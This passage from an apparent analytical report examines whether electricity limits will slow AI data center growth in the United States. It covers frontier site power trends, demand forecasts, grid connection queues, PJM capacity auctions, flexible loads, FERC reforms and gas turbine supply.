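| March 2028 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 MW | about 4,090 MW |
| May 2028 | Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | about 4,640 MW |

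New Carlisle has already reached the first of these marks. The first two records are within normal variation around the trend, but the three for 2028 have only about half the predicted power. When Epoch AI fitted a line with a bend to all eleven records, past and planned, power after the bend grew only 1.5-fold a year, or doubled every 20 months.

Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown at most. The past records contain errors in both power and date, and when Epoch AI varied these values at random, the estimated growth rate ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year. At the slower rates, all five planned records would be on trend.

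The list may also be missing sites. Epoch AI includes a data center only once construction has started, and according to its *AI data centers*, the largest ones go from empty land to operation in under two years. Construction of a site that opens in May 2028 might not have started when Epoch AI published the analysis in September 2026. But the researchers believe they have found most of the record holders through 2028, and planned sites are more likely to open late than early. The true record in mid-2028 could well be above 2.3 GW, but 4.6 GW looks unlikely.

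Even a real slowdown in power growth wouldn't prove that electricity was the cause, because developers might have run short of money or chips, or decided to link several sites instead of enlarging one. Growth in computing capacity could also slow less than growth in power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, are due to open. It expected the seven-month doubling to resume then.

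The planned sites are also large enough for the training runs in EPRI's forecast. With cooling and other overhead, Fairwater's 2,263 MW comes to about 2.7 GW of facility power, and EPRI expects the largest run of 2028 to need 1 to 2 GW. If the largest site's power then kept growing at only 1.5-fold a year, it would be about 5 GW at the start of 2030, enough for a run at the low end of EPRI's range. A 16 GW run would need three sites of that size.

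Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) report in *US Grid Constraints* that many leading developers are planning Texas campuses of 5 GW or more with their own power plants, though they think only a few of the projects look real. Past announcements are a mixed guide to future power use. OpenAI has come close to its plan for 1.2 GW at Abilene by the end of 2026, since 824 MW of IT power implies about 1.15 GW in total. But Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier runs would need linked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027, which would take more than two sites the size of the largest one Epoch AI expects to be open by then.

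### Total demand

Total demand also matters, because a frontier run competes with every other data center for the same power plants, lines and transformers. EPRI assumed that the world's AI data centers had 10 GW of capacity in 2025, half of it in the United States, and Horton took his starting figure of 5 GW from that US share. Epoch AI later estimated the world total at 30 GW at the end of 2025, three times EPRI's figure.

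EPRI derived the 10 GW figure in two ways. The first used an estimate by the research organization RAND that AI servers consumed 15% of data center electricity in 2024. Data centers worldwide drew 47 GW on average, so AI servers drew about 7 GW. If they ran at 70% of their capacity, their total capacity was 10 GW. The second used a count of AI chips, which gave 6 GW for mid-2024. That would have grown to about 9 GW by 2025.

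Part of the gap between 10 GW and 30 GW is due to timing, because the lower figure describes the fleet at about the start of 2025 and the higher one the fleet at the end. But at 70% a year, the fastest growth EPRI considered, 10 GW would become only 17 GW in twelve months, so either the starting figure was too low or the fleet grew much faster than that. EPRI also assumed that the United States has 50% of the fleet, which may be too low, since the country's share of computing performance is 75% in the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At those shares, the United States would have 15 to 22 GW of the 30 GW at the end of 2025.

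EPRI's projection of 50 GW for American AI in 2030 builds on this low baseline. It summarises several methods, whose results range from 30 GW, if investment in AI grows by only 5% a year, to 70 GW, if chip factories expand as fast as RAND thought plausible. One method estimates that power use will grow by 64% a year, based on the growth in installed chips and allowing for better efficiency. At that rate, 15 GW at the end of 2025 would become 108 GW four years later. Ostrovsky's more recent figure for 2030, which also assumes the trend continues, is 100 GW.

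Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a much higher forecast, with the American buildout for all data centers going from "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". The plus signs suggest that these are annual additions. They also forecast that data centers will be buying over 50 GW of on-site power equipment annually by 2029, which would make little sense if the country were adding only 84 GW in total. If annual additions rise steadily, they total about 260 GW from 2026 through 2030.

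This forecast assumes that growth will slow. Annual additions that quadruple in four years grow by 41% a year. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Allowing for a 40% annual gain in efficiency, the power needed for each year's new chips has been growing by nearly 80% a year.

Energy agencies usually forecast annual consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh) rather than capacity in gigawatts (GW). A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 TWh a year is an average of 0.114 GW. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that all the world's data centers, AI and otherwise, would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, up from about 485 TWh in 2025. That is an average of 114 GW, up from 55 GW. Capacity has to be larger than the average because data centers don't run at full power all year. The table assumes that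 average use is 70% of capacity, based on EPRI's figure. The two U.S. forecasts in TWh come from Mytton's compilation in *AI data center energy in 2026*.

| Forecast | What it covers | Published figure | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, November 2026 | World, all data centers, 2030 | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW |
| IEA, in Mytton | United States, all data centers, 2030 | 426 TWh | 49 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in Mytton | United States, all data centers, 2028 | 325 to 580 TWh | 37 to 66 GW |
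| EPRI | United States, AI only, 2030 | over 50 GW of capacity | over 35 GW |
| Ostrovsky | United States, AI only, 2030 | 100 GW of capacity | 70 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | United States, all data centers, additions in 2026–2030 | about 260 GW of capacity (summed from the yearly figures) | about 180 GW |

Under the last forecast, new American data centers would use far more electricity than the IEA expects all data centers worldwide to use. Some of the disagreement comes from the forecasts' different purposes. The IEA bases its projection on governments' stated policies and expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to hold growth back, so its 114 GW already includes part of the limit in question and isn't evidence that developers want so little. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues track individual buildings and chips, which should make their forecast more reliable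 for the next year or two than for 2030. They also sell their data to companies with a stake in the buildout. An average of 180 GW would be more than a third of all the electricity America now generates.

A single frontier run would use a modest share of any of these totals. If American AI reaches 100 GW, a 9 GW run would use about a tenth of that power.

### Reasons to expect less

Forecasts based on requests to utilities deserve the most skepticism. A developer who hasn't chosen a site can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it is offered first, so one data center may appear in several forecasts. Other developers apply for power before they have a customer, hoping to sell the site. Mytton describes such lists of projects more as claims on future power than as direct forecasts.

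Ohio gives some idea of how much of this demand is real. The utility AEP Ohio had requests for 30 GW of data centers. In 2025 state regulators approved rules that make large new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they ask for, even if they use less, and the requests fell to 13 GW.

Published forecasts have been far off even over short periods. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites an estimate that data centers could use close to 1,050 TWh in 2026. They used 485 TWh in 2025, so their consumption would have had to more than double in a year. The IEA now expects them to reach that level about four years later.

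In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), Amory Lovins, a physicist who co-founded the energy institute RMI, draws a comparison with 1999, when the coal industry promoted the claim that information technology would soon need half of America's electricity. Officials and investors believed it, and Lovins argues that the country built hundreds of unneeded power plants as a result. Data centers still used only 4.4% of American electricity in 2023.

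The 1999 forecast failed partly because it was based on an estimate that the internet already used 8% of the country's electricity. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the figures and found them about eight times too high. Koomey is still critical of work in this field. He and Masanet write in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigor.

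This time the best-documented error about present power use is an underestimate, since EPRI's baseline for 2025 now looks too low. Estimates of growth at the largest sites are also more reliable than estimates of the total, because Epoch AI can check buildings and cooling equipment against satellite images. Lovins's warning applies better to the forecasts for 2030, which depend on investors increasing their spending every year. If spending stops growing, much of the expected demand will disappear, and so will much of the power shortage.

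Inflated requests can still cause delays. A utility has to study how a proposed data center would affect its grid before it knows whether the project will go ahead, and developers who are ready to build have to wait during the study.

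## Why connecting to the grid takes years

Connecting a gigawatt data center to the grid often takes several years. A developer can build one in 12 to 18 months, according to the *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) from PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest grid in the United States. PJM's grid serves 66 million people between New Jersey and Chicago and includes the data centers of Northern Virginia. A new site needs local lines that can carry its power and enough power plants in the region to supply it when demand peaks. A shortage of either can delay a site that is otherwise finished.

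### What happens after a developer asks for 1 GW

The developer applies to the utility that owns the local lines, giving the location, the amount of power and the date of each stage. Engineers at the utility, often working with the regional grid operator, add the data center to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. They switch off each major line and transformer in the model, one at a time. Each time, they check whether the rest can carry the load without overheating or letting the voltage sag, and an extra gigawatt usually overloads at least one of them.

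The study therefore ends with a price and a list of network upgrades, which may include a new substation, heavier wires on existing lines, stronger circuit breakers or a new line. The developer signs an agreement and puts up money, the utility orders the equipment and gets permits, and crews build and test the connection. The utility energizes the site only after this work is done, normally in stages.

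Connection dates often slip. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that agree to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later push the date to 2029, because they can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner or because the network upgrades will take that long. In the article *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to take longer than the one or two years companies hope for. In the same article, Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies points out that utilities don't generally connect customers they can't serve reliably. A shortage is therefore more likely to cause long waits or interruptible connections than blackouts.

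Speculative requests can raise other developers' bills as well as delay their studies. If engineers study requests in order of arrival and assume that every earlier project will go ahead, they count spare capacity as taken by data centers that nobody will build. The next developer is then billed for upgrades that may not be needed, and the engineers have to redo the work when the speculative project drops out.

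### The queue for new power plants

A new power plant goes through a similar study, except that the engineers check whether its output would overload the lines. Works in Progress reports that the median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. For plants that opened in 2025, the median time from request to operation was five years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research cited by Osmonbekov. These medians leave out projects that never opened. They also reflect older rules, since a plant that opened in 2025 after five years applied around 2020, under the rules of that time.

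Those rules were usually first come, first served. Suppose a study finds that one plant needs a $100 million line, and engineers then study the next plant in the queue as if the line will be built. If the first developer withdraws, the second may have to pay for the line and may withdraw as well, which forces a new study of the third. Applying cost little compared with building a plant, so developers filed requests at several sites to find out where connecting was cheap, which led to more withdrawals and more repeated studies.

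PJM now studies projects in groups and gives priority to those that are ready to build. It expects new applications to take one to two years. The first group under the new system produced 84 projects totaling 14.4 GW, and PJM added 41 projects to the next group through a fast track. PJM also proposed a temporary process for up to ten large plants a year (Troutman Energy Report, 2026).

PJM argues that its queue is no longer the main obstacle. Projects totaling about 57 GW have finished their studies and have signed or been offered a connection agreement, but many of them are not progressing. Since 2020, developers have canceled 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, more than half of it gas. Permitting accounts for 29% of the construction schedule changes PJM has recorded since 2023, and equipment shortages account for many of the rest.

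PJM has an obvious interest in this explanation, since critics have long blamed its queue. A plant that could open by June 2027 probably entered the queue between 2015 and 2021, and a project may lose its financing during such a long wait. But the canceled agreements are good evidence that faster studies won't be enough. PJM estimates that its benchmark gas plant now takes 44 months to develop, up from 24.

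### Transmission lines and transformers

A data center may be approved and a power plant finished before the utility has a line to connect them. A long transmission line can take ten years to complete, since it crosses the land of many owners and often several jurisdictions, any of which can object. Delays are already affecting the largest data center hub, in Virginia. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) attributes significant changes in the import limits of three areas, including Dominion's Virginia territory, to late transmission upgrades.

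Waiting for transformers is a separate source of delay. Power plants need them to raise their output to the voltage of the transmission lines, and data centers need them to lower it again. PJM gives a wait of three to four years for the type that power plants use, up from 18 months in the past, while Horton reported five years or more for high-voltage transformers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also give three to four years, but they use PJM's report elsewhere in their article, so their figure may not be independent.

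Both figures can be right, because the wait for a transformer depends on its size and voltage, the manufacturer, and whether the buyer has already reserved a place in the factory's schedule. Three to four years seems a reasonable planning figure for an ordinary power plant, and five or more for the largest units or for buyers without a reservation. On those figures, a transformer ordered today would arrive between late 2029 and late 2031. Some of the largest developers shorten their wait by ordering equipment before choosing a site.

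These delays overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the total. A factory can build the transformer while the utility is still getting permits for the line.

### Why a gigawatt of solar counts for less

Grid operators also need to know that plants will be running when supply is tightest, and rated output is a poor guide to that. They therefore give each type of plant an accredited capacity, the share of its rated output that they count on at those times. To calculate this, PJM simulates many combinations of weather, demand and breakdowns. It then adds a small amount of one type of plant, such as solar, and works out how much perfectly reliable capacity would reduce the risk of a shortage by the same amount.

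The table uses PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*. ELCC stands for effective load carrying capability, the technical name for this measure. The last column shows the rated output needed for one accredited gigawatt in 2029/30.

| Resource | Rating for 2028/29 | Rating for 2029/30 | Rated output per accredited GW |
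|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels that track the sun | 10% | 7% | 14.3 GW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% | 2.7 GW |
| Four-hour batteries | 59% | 57% | 1.8 GW |
| Ten-hour batteries | 78% | 76% | 1.3 GW |
| Gas turbine (simple) | 67% | 59% | 1.7 GW |
| Gas turbine (combined cycle) | 78% | 75% | 1.3 GW |
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% | 1.0 GW |
| Customers who agree to cut their use | 91% | 90% | 1.1 GW |

Solar does badly because PJM's greatest risk is shifting to winter mornings, when people turn up the heating before sunrise. Each new solar farm also produces power at the same hours as the existing ones, so it adds supply only when shortages are already unlikely. Batteries also help less as more are added. A four-hour battery covers an evening peak well, but a cold spell can last much longer, and once a grid has enough batteries for the short shortages, most of the remaining risk comes from long ones.

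Gas plants lose part of their rating too, because they can break down or run short of fuel in severe cold. A simple turbine that can also burn oil is credited with 76% of its rating for 2029/30, compared with 59% for one that can burn only gas.

These discounts considerably reduce how much capacity the queue counts for. PJM's second group of projects under the new system has 29.8 GW of rated output, of which solar is the largest part at 11.6 GW. The table has no rating for the 4.3 GW of hybrid projects, which combine technologies. At the 2028/29 ratings, and assuming four-hour batteries, the other 25.5 GW would count for only 10 or 11 GW.

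### PJM's two short auctions

The reserve margin is the capacity a grid has above its expected peak demand. PJM's current target is 20%, which it calculates should limit shortages to about one day in ten years. For the year from June 2027, it forecast a peak of 164,579 MW, and adding 20% gives about 197,500 MW of rated output. The average plant counts for 77.2% of its rating (Langbein 2025, *27/28 BRA Results*), so PJM needed 152,400 MW of accredited capacity. This is less than the forecast peak only because accredited capacity is counted after plants' ratings are reduced.

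PJM buys this capacity at auction, paying owners to keep their plants available. The auction for 2027/28 bought 134,478 MW, and utilities that arrange their own supply contributed another 11,299 MW. The total was 6,623 MW short, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). PJM later lowered this figure to 6,517 MW by subtracting 106.5 MW for customers who will use less when prices are high.

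In the next auction, held in July 2026 for 2028/29, PJM bought 138,318 MW and fell 6,831 MW short, a result about as bad as the previous auction's. According to the American Public Power Association, these were the first two auctions in which the whole region fell short.

| Year beginning in June | Price per accredited MW per day | Target reserve margin | Reserve margin achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
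| 2024 | $29 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025 | $270 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026 | $329 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027 | $333 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028 | $325 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The price rose more than tenfold but attracted very little new supply. New plants and expansions of existing ones contributed only 525 MW to the July auction, down from 774 MW in the one before. PJM bought 3.8 GW more than in the previous auction, mainly because it had raised its accreditation ratings and fewer owners had held plants back. Its requirement rose by 3.6 GW, with only about a third of the increase due to a higher demand forecast and the rest due to a change in the reserve calculation.

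A higher price could hardly have brought in more supply in the time available. PJM held the July auction about 23 months before the plants had to be ready, but its benchmark gas plant takes 44 months to complete. A price cap kept out some offers, but accepting all of them would still have left PJM about 5.6 GW short. PJM thinks the cap also encourages plant owners to sell to neighboring regions, so removing it might have added somewhat more supply than those offers alone.

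PJM has more than 95% of the capacity it wants, and expects to keep operating despite the shortfall, with thinner reserves and a higher risk of outages. It also planned an emergency auction for the autumn of 2026, with results due by December 2, to buy 6.8 GW under contracts lasting as late as 2043. Even a successful auction would only postpone the problem, because data center demand in the region could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

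Part of the shortage may come from an error in PJM's model. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reconstructed the model and concluded that PJM has 3.8 GW more reliable capacity than it counts. Gas turbines produce more power in cold air, and owners have protected their plants against freezing since a severe winter storm in 2022. Even if this is right, PJM would still be about 3 GW short while demand keeps rising.

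### When the country runs out of headroom

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculated power headroom across the United States. They define a region's headroom as its accredited capacity minus its peak demand and required reserves. They tracked 40,000 generators, estimated an opening date for each new one, and applied the local accreditation rules. By their estimate, American headroom is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

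Most new construction doesn't help much with this. The firm expects solar and batteries each to add more than 20 GW of rated output a year, but it expects gas to add less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027. After discounts and retirements, the total comes to about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. It also expects 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 alone, so demand from data centers would grow faster than supply even if nobody else used more electricity.

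Demand would also outpace the new capacity under a milder forecast, but by a few gigawatts a year instead of tens. Osmonbekov reports that NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, expects summer peak demand, including Canada's, to grow by more than 224 GW in ten years, or about 22 GW a year.

But a region with negative headroom can keep connecting data centers if it accepts the greater risk that comes with thinner reserves. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to establish that PJM could refuse large new customers until it had enough capacity and transmission. FERC denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that a skillful developer can find spare capacity that utilities have missed. Its national estimate also follows each grid operator's own methods, so if PJM undercounts its plants by 3.8 GW, the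 national estimate is probably too pessimistic as well.

The calculation also assumes that every new customer needs full power during the worst hour of the year, and data centers may not.

### Data centers that can cut their use

Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load the grid could take if that load drew less power when demand was highest. Their paper, *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), is the source of the 76 GW estimate that Ostrovsky cites. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions, which together cover about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to every hour and assumed that each region could safely supply as much as its highest past peak for the season. Whenever the total exceeded that level, the new load had to draw less power.

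The study estimated that the regions could together add 76 GW of new load if the new users gave up 0.25% of the electricity they could have used in a year. The total rose to 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. At the 0.25% level, the cuts lasted 1.7 hours on average, and the new users kept at least half their power in almost 90% of the affected hours. The grid has this much room because average US electricity use is only about half of peak use.

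The trade looks very good for a developer, who gains 8,760 hours by opening a year earlier and loses the equivalent of 22 hours a year. Even if all 22 hours fell within a single 100-day training run, the run would lose less than 1% of its time, plus the time needed to save the model and restart.

Some AI companies already tolerate more downtime than this. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's AI data centers have no backup generators and aim to run only 99% of the time. That allows 88 hours of downtime a year, although equipment failures will account for some of it.

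The main weakness of the Duke estimate is that it leaves out transmission. A region may have plenty of power on a mild afternoon while the line to the data center is full, and the line may be full far more often than the region is short of power. The researchers presented the result as a first estimate of how much demand the power plants could support, and it doesn't show that any particular site could get a gigawatt.

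The assumption about past peaks is also optimistic. Plants break down or close for maintenance, and some of those that met earlier peaks have since retired. PJM's recent auctions suggest that it can't meet its reliability standard even for the demand it already expects, so a flexible data center there would probably have to cut back more often than in the study. Data centers will also have to share the 76 GW with factories, electric cars and heat pumps, and Ostrovsky projects that American AI alone may need 100 GW by 2030.

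Practical experience is still limited. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours. The result is encouraging, but the cluster was tiny compared with a frontier site. The same year, Google agreed with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee to reduce some of its AI work when electricity demand is high. PJM has long paid customers to cut their use, and it values a promised cut almost as highly as a nuclear plant (last row of the ratings table). Yet customers of all kinds offered 7.7 GW of cuts in the July 2026 auction, slightly less than the 7.9 GW in the previous one. PJM also wants more evidence of how flexible data centers are, since more than 90% of their current demand is continuous.

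The engineering needed to pause a data center looks manageable, at least for training. Getting a faster connection in exchange is harder, because a utility has to offer one, and many connection rules treat a data center that can pause the same as a hospital that needs constant power.

### What regulators have changed

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave six regional grid operators 60 days to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. FERC asked for faster studies, protection of other customers from the costs, clear terms for data centers with their own generators, and new kinds of service for users that can cut their demand. Many lawyers had expected FERC to propose a national rule instead, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

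Two of the requested changes could shorten the wait. Operators would offer temporary, interruptible service so that a data center could open before the utility finishes the network upgrades. They would also study a power plant faster if it is within about two substations of the data center it serves, as White & Case explains. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested applying the new rules to single sites with a peak demand of 50 MW or more, which would cover any frontier cluster.

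The orders don't connect anyone to the grid by themselves, because they don't change any operator's rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. FERC's authority is also limited. It claims control over transmission service, the studies behind it and the cost of network upgrades, while states keep control over retail sales and where data centers are built, according to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026).

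PJM ran into that boundary almost immediately. In January, its board decided that large new users should either bring their own generating capacity or accept cuts to their supply when PJM asked for them. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision left PJM without its closest equivalent to the Duke proposal, though FERC objected to how PJM would impose flexibility, not to flexibility itself.

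PJM tried again on November 16, when it proposed studying large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This makes technical sense, because a power plant next to a data center can remove the need for upgrades that either would require alone. But it would shorten only the study stage, so a developer who applied in 2027 and got the results in 2028 could still have to wait for a transformer.

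Texas has acted more independently, as FERC has little authority over the state's main grid, which ERCOT operates. To discourage phantom projects, Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires new users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas. The law also lets ERCOT cut off large new users before homes in an emergency.

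ERCOT is also starting to study large requests in batches instead of one by one. The first round, known as Batch Zero, includes terms for data centers that combine their own generators with a grid connection, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe. Most data centers that generate their own power plan to run on it until their grid connection arrives, so a five-year wait for the grid need not delay training by five years.

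## New power plants and on-site generation

How much time a data center saves by generating its own power depends on how soon its developer can get generators. Rented turbines can arrive by truck and start running within weeks, but a large new turbine ordered today may not arrive until 2032. Most plants that developers are building for AI run on natural gas.

### The machines on offer

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and sends the hot exhaust past a set of blades, which turn a generator. The largest turbines produce about 400 MW each. Utilities usually add a steam turbine driven by the exhaust heat. This arrangement, called combined cycle, converts more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Small turbines include aeroderivatives, which are jet engines adapted for use on the ground. Reciprocating engines have pistons like a car engine, though some are 14 meters long. Fuel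 cells produce electricity without burning the gas, by combining hydrogen from it with oxygen, and they emit very little pollution apart from carbon dioxide.

Most of the table comes from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). For large turbines, the cost is Latitude Media's figure for plants due in 2030 or 2031, and the wait comes from Utility Dive.

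| Machine | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Wait for delivery, then installation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine, combined cycle | about 400 MW | $2,000 or more | over 5 years, then about 2 years | Places in the factory's queue |
| Small gas turbine | 5 to 60 MW | $1,500 to $2,000 | 1 to 3 years, then 2 to 4 weeks | Factory queue, air permits |
| Reciprocating engine | 0.5 to 20 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months, then up to 10 months for the larger models | Air permits, upkeep of many units |
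| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000 to $4,000 | a few weeks to install after delivery | Price, no record at gigawatt scale |

Large plants are no longer the cheap option for anyone ordering now. Those due in the next few years cost $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt, according to Latitude Media. But Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expects turbines alone to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027 and says they make up 20% to 30% of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which implies $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt for the whole plant.

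Engine makers can expand production more easily than turbine makers. Turbine blades must survive extreme heat, so they are made from special nickel alloys. Western production of the blades is concentrated in four companies that also supply jet engines. Reciprocating engines run cooler and consist mostly of ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines at several AI sites, expects its output to grow from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Utilities also buy few engines, so AI developers face less competition for them.

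Small machines need less spare capacity too. A site that needs 1 GW at all times might plan for one machine to break down while another is undergoing maintenance. With 400 MW turbines, it would need three to carry the load and two spares, or 2 GW in total. With 4 MW engines, two spares would add less than 1%. A large fleet will often have more than two engines out of service, but even so, Pandey and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's campus in Texas has only 10% to 17% extra capacity for this purpose.

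Developers often use whatever generating equipment is available. The pipeline company Williams chose 30 machines of four different models for a 200 MW plant serving Meta in New Albany, Ohio. In *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, Robb (2026) describes developers turning to factory-built boilers because new gas turbines won't arrive until 2032.

Nuclear power will probably add little before 2030. Michael Thomas, who runs the energy data company Cleanview, told Latitude Media that restarting a closed reactor, as Microsoft has arranged at Three Mile Island, takes a few years but is almost certain to work. He said small modular reactors may arrive too late for the AI race. Developers can also buy the output of a working reactor. Amazon plans to draw power at a site beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, reaching 1,200 MW by 2032. Such deals leave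 less power for everyone else, so Texas regulators have attached conditions to similar ones. In two cases, the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes if the grid operator asks.

### Why turbines are scarce and for sale at the same time

In November 2026, a Wood Mackenzie analyst told Reuters that new gas turbines take six years on average to reach American buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026). In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had noted surging availability on the resale market. These reports can both be true because a new order goes to the back of the factory's queue, while a resale buyer takes over someone else's place near the front.

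Buyers wait years for new gas turbines because orders exceed what manufacturers can make. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers, was taking reservations for 2031. The company aims to deliver 20 GW a year, according to the American Public Power Association, so its 116 GW backlog would take almost six years to fill. Luckow (2026) reports in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* that customers worldwide ordered more than 100 GW of turbines in 2025, while Wood Mackenzie estimates that factories can make only 60 to 70 GW a year. At those rates, each year of orders adds about six months to the wait.

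Some companies without a site paid deposits to join the queue for turbines, which they hoped to use or sell. Other buyers lost their projects after ordering. Holbrook and colleagues describe one delivery slot that sold for 16% above the fixed price, or 46% above it with all costs included. A buyer who pays such a premium can get a turbine in about two years instead of five. If the shortage were ending, owners would have to sell their slots at a discount.

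Used turbines are also on the market. Those in good condition sell for $1,500 to $1,700 per kilowatt, compared with $2,000 to $2,500 for new ones, according to figures collected by Reuters. 凤凰网's *AI太缺电，意外带火了一门旧生意* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, notes that there are too few used turbines to fill the gap.

Smaller generating equipment has been easier to get than large turbines. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated in early 2026 that buyers had already claimed over 90% of the large turbines due in 2028. For the smaller systems that data centers use on site, the share was about 65% for 2028 and 33% for 2029, according to Latitude Media. The analysts concluded that "generation equipment is increasingly not the primary bottleneck." Buyers have probably claimed some of the unsold capacity since then. Holbrook and colleagues counted about 20 GW of new orders for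 on-site AI power in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and one dealer told Reuters that even a new 14.5 MW turbine now takes five years to get.

Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. Siemens Energy plans to increase its annual capacity from about 20 GW to more than 30 GW by 2028 to 2030. To avoid depending on one kind of customer, it has reserved some capacity for utilities, even though data centers would pay more for faster delivery. Data centers account for about a quarter of its turbine demand, according to SupplyChainBrain's *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines*. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has returned to the American market.

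These additions come too late for the power plants due to open soon. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast less than 10 GW of new gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, partly because satellite images show too few plants in advanced construction. In the boom of the early 2000s, the country added 40 GW of power plants each year, more than four times as much. GE alone shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, about as much as all the world's factories can make today.

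The low figures for 2026 and 2027 mostly reflect decisions made several years ago. The developer of a large plant that opens in 2027 probably had to order its turbine by about 2023, soon after a slump in which annual production at both GE and Siemens fell below 10 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect more gas plants from 2028, but Wood Mackenzie's forecast of 63 GW from 2026 to 2030 still averages less than 13 GW a year, about a third of the earlier pace.

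### With the grid or without it

An off-grid data center has no working connection to the public grid and relies entirely on its own power plant. Meta has designed its Ohio campus never to connect. The American grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, with about six hours of outages a year. A single plant needs many spare generators to match that. Off-grid power became more attractive once AI companies decided they could tolerate more downtime.

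Other sites use their own generators until the grid connection arrives. Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, opened in 2024 with an 8 MW grid connection and about a dozen gas turbines to supply the rest. When the full connection arrives, the operator can keep the generators as backup instead of buying diesel ones. This arrangement works well for training because large clusters already have frequent interruptions. The developer can do without most of the spare generators and add customers' work later, when the grid makes the supply more reliable.

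A data center can also run its own plant in parallel with the grid. New rules in Texas let a 1,000 MW site connect provided it never draws more than, say, 100 MW from the grid. This doesn't bring the grid connection any sooner, but once connected, the site can start with the 100 MW and grow as its generators arrive, without waiting for lines that could carry the full load.

### Where projects fail

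Financing is often the first obstacle, since an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. Lenders want a long-term contract with a reliable customer, but the customer won't sign without a credible opening date. The developer can't offer a date before paying deposits on the equipment, and it needs the loan to pay them. xAI avoided this problem by building its own plant. Other developers use a company such as VoltaGrid, which owns the generators and sells the electricity much as a utility would. At some Oracle sites, different companies supply the building and the power under separate contracts, so the customer may have to pay for one while waiting for the other.

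Gas plants also need an air permit. Regulators look at a plant's potential to emit, the pollution it would produce running at full power all year. The main concerns are nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, and carbon monoxide. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of either in a year needs a full federal review. For combined-cycle plants, the threshold is 100 tons. The review involves modeling the plant's effect on the air, inviting public comment and installing the best available pollution controls, and it can take a year or more.

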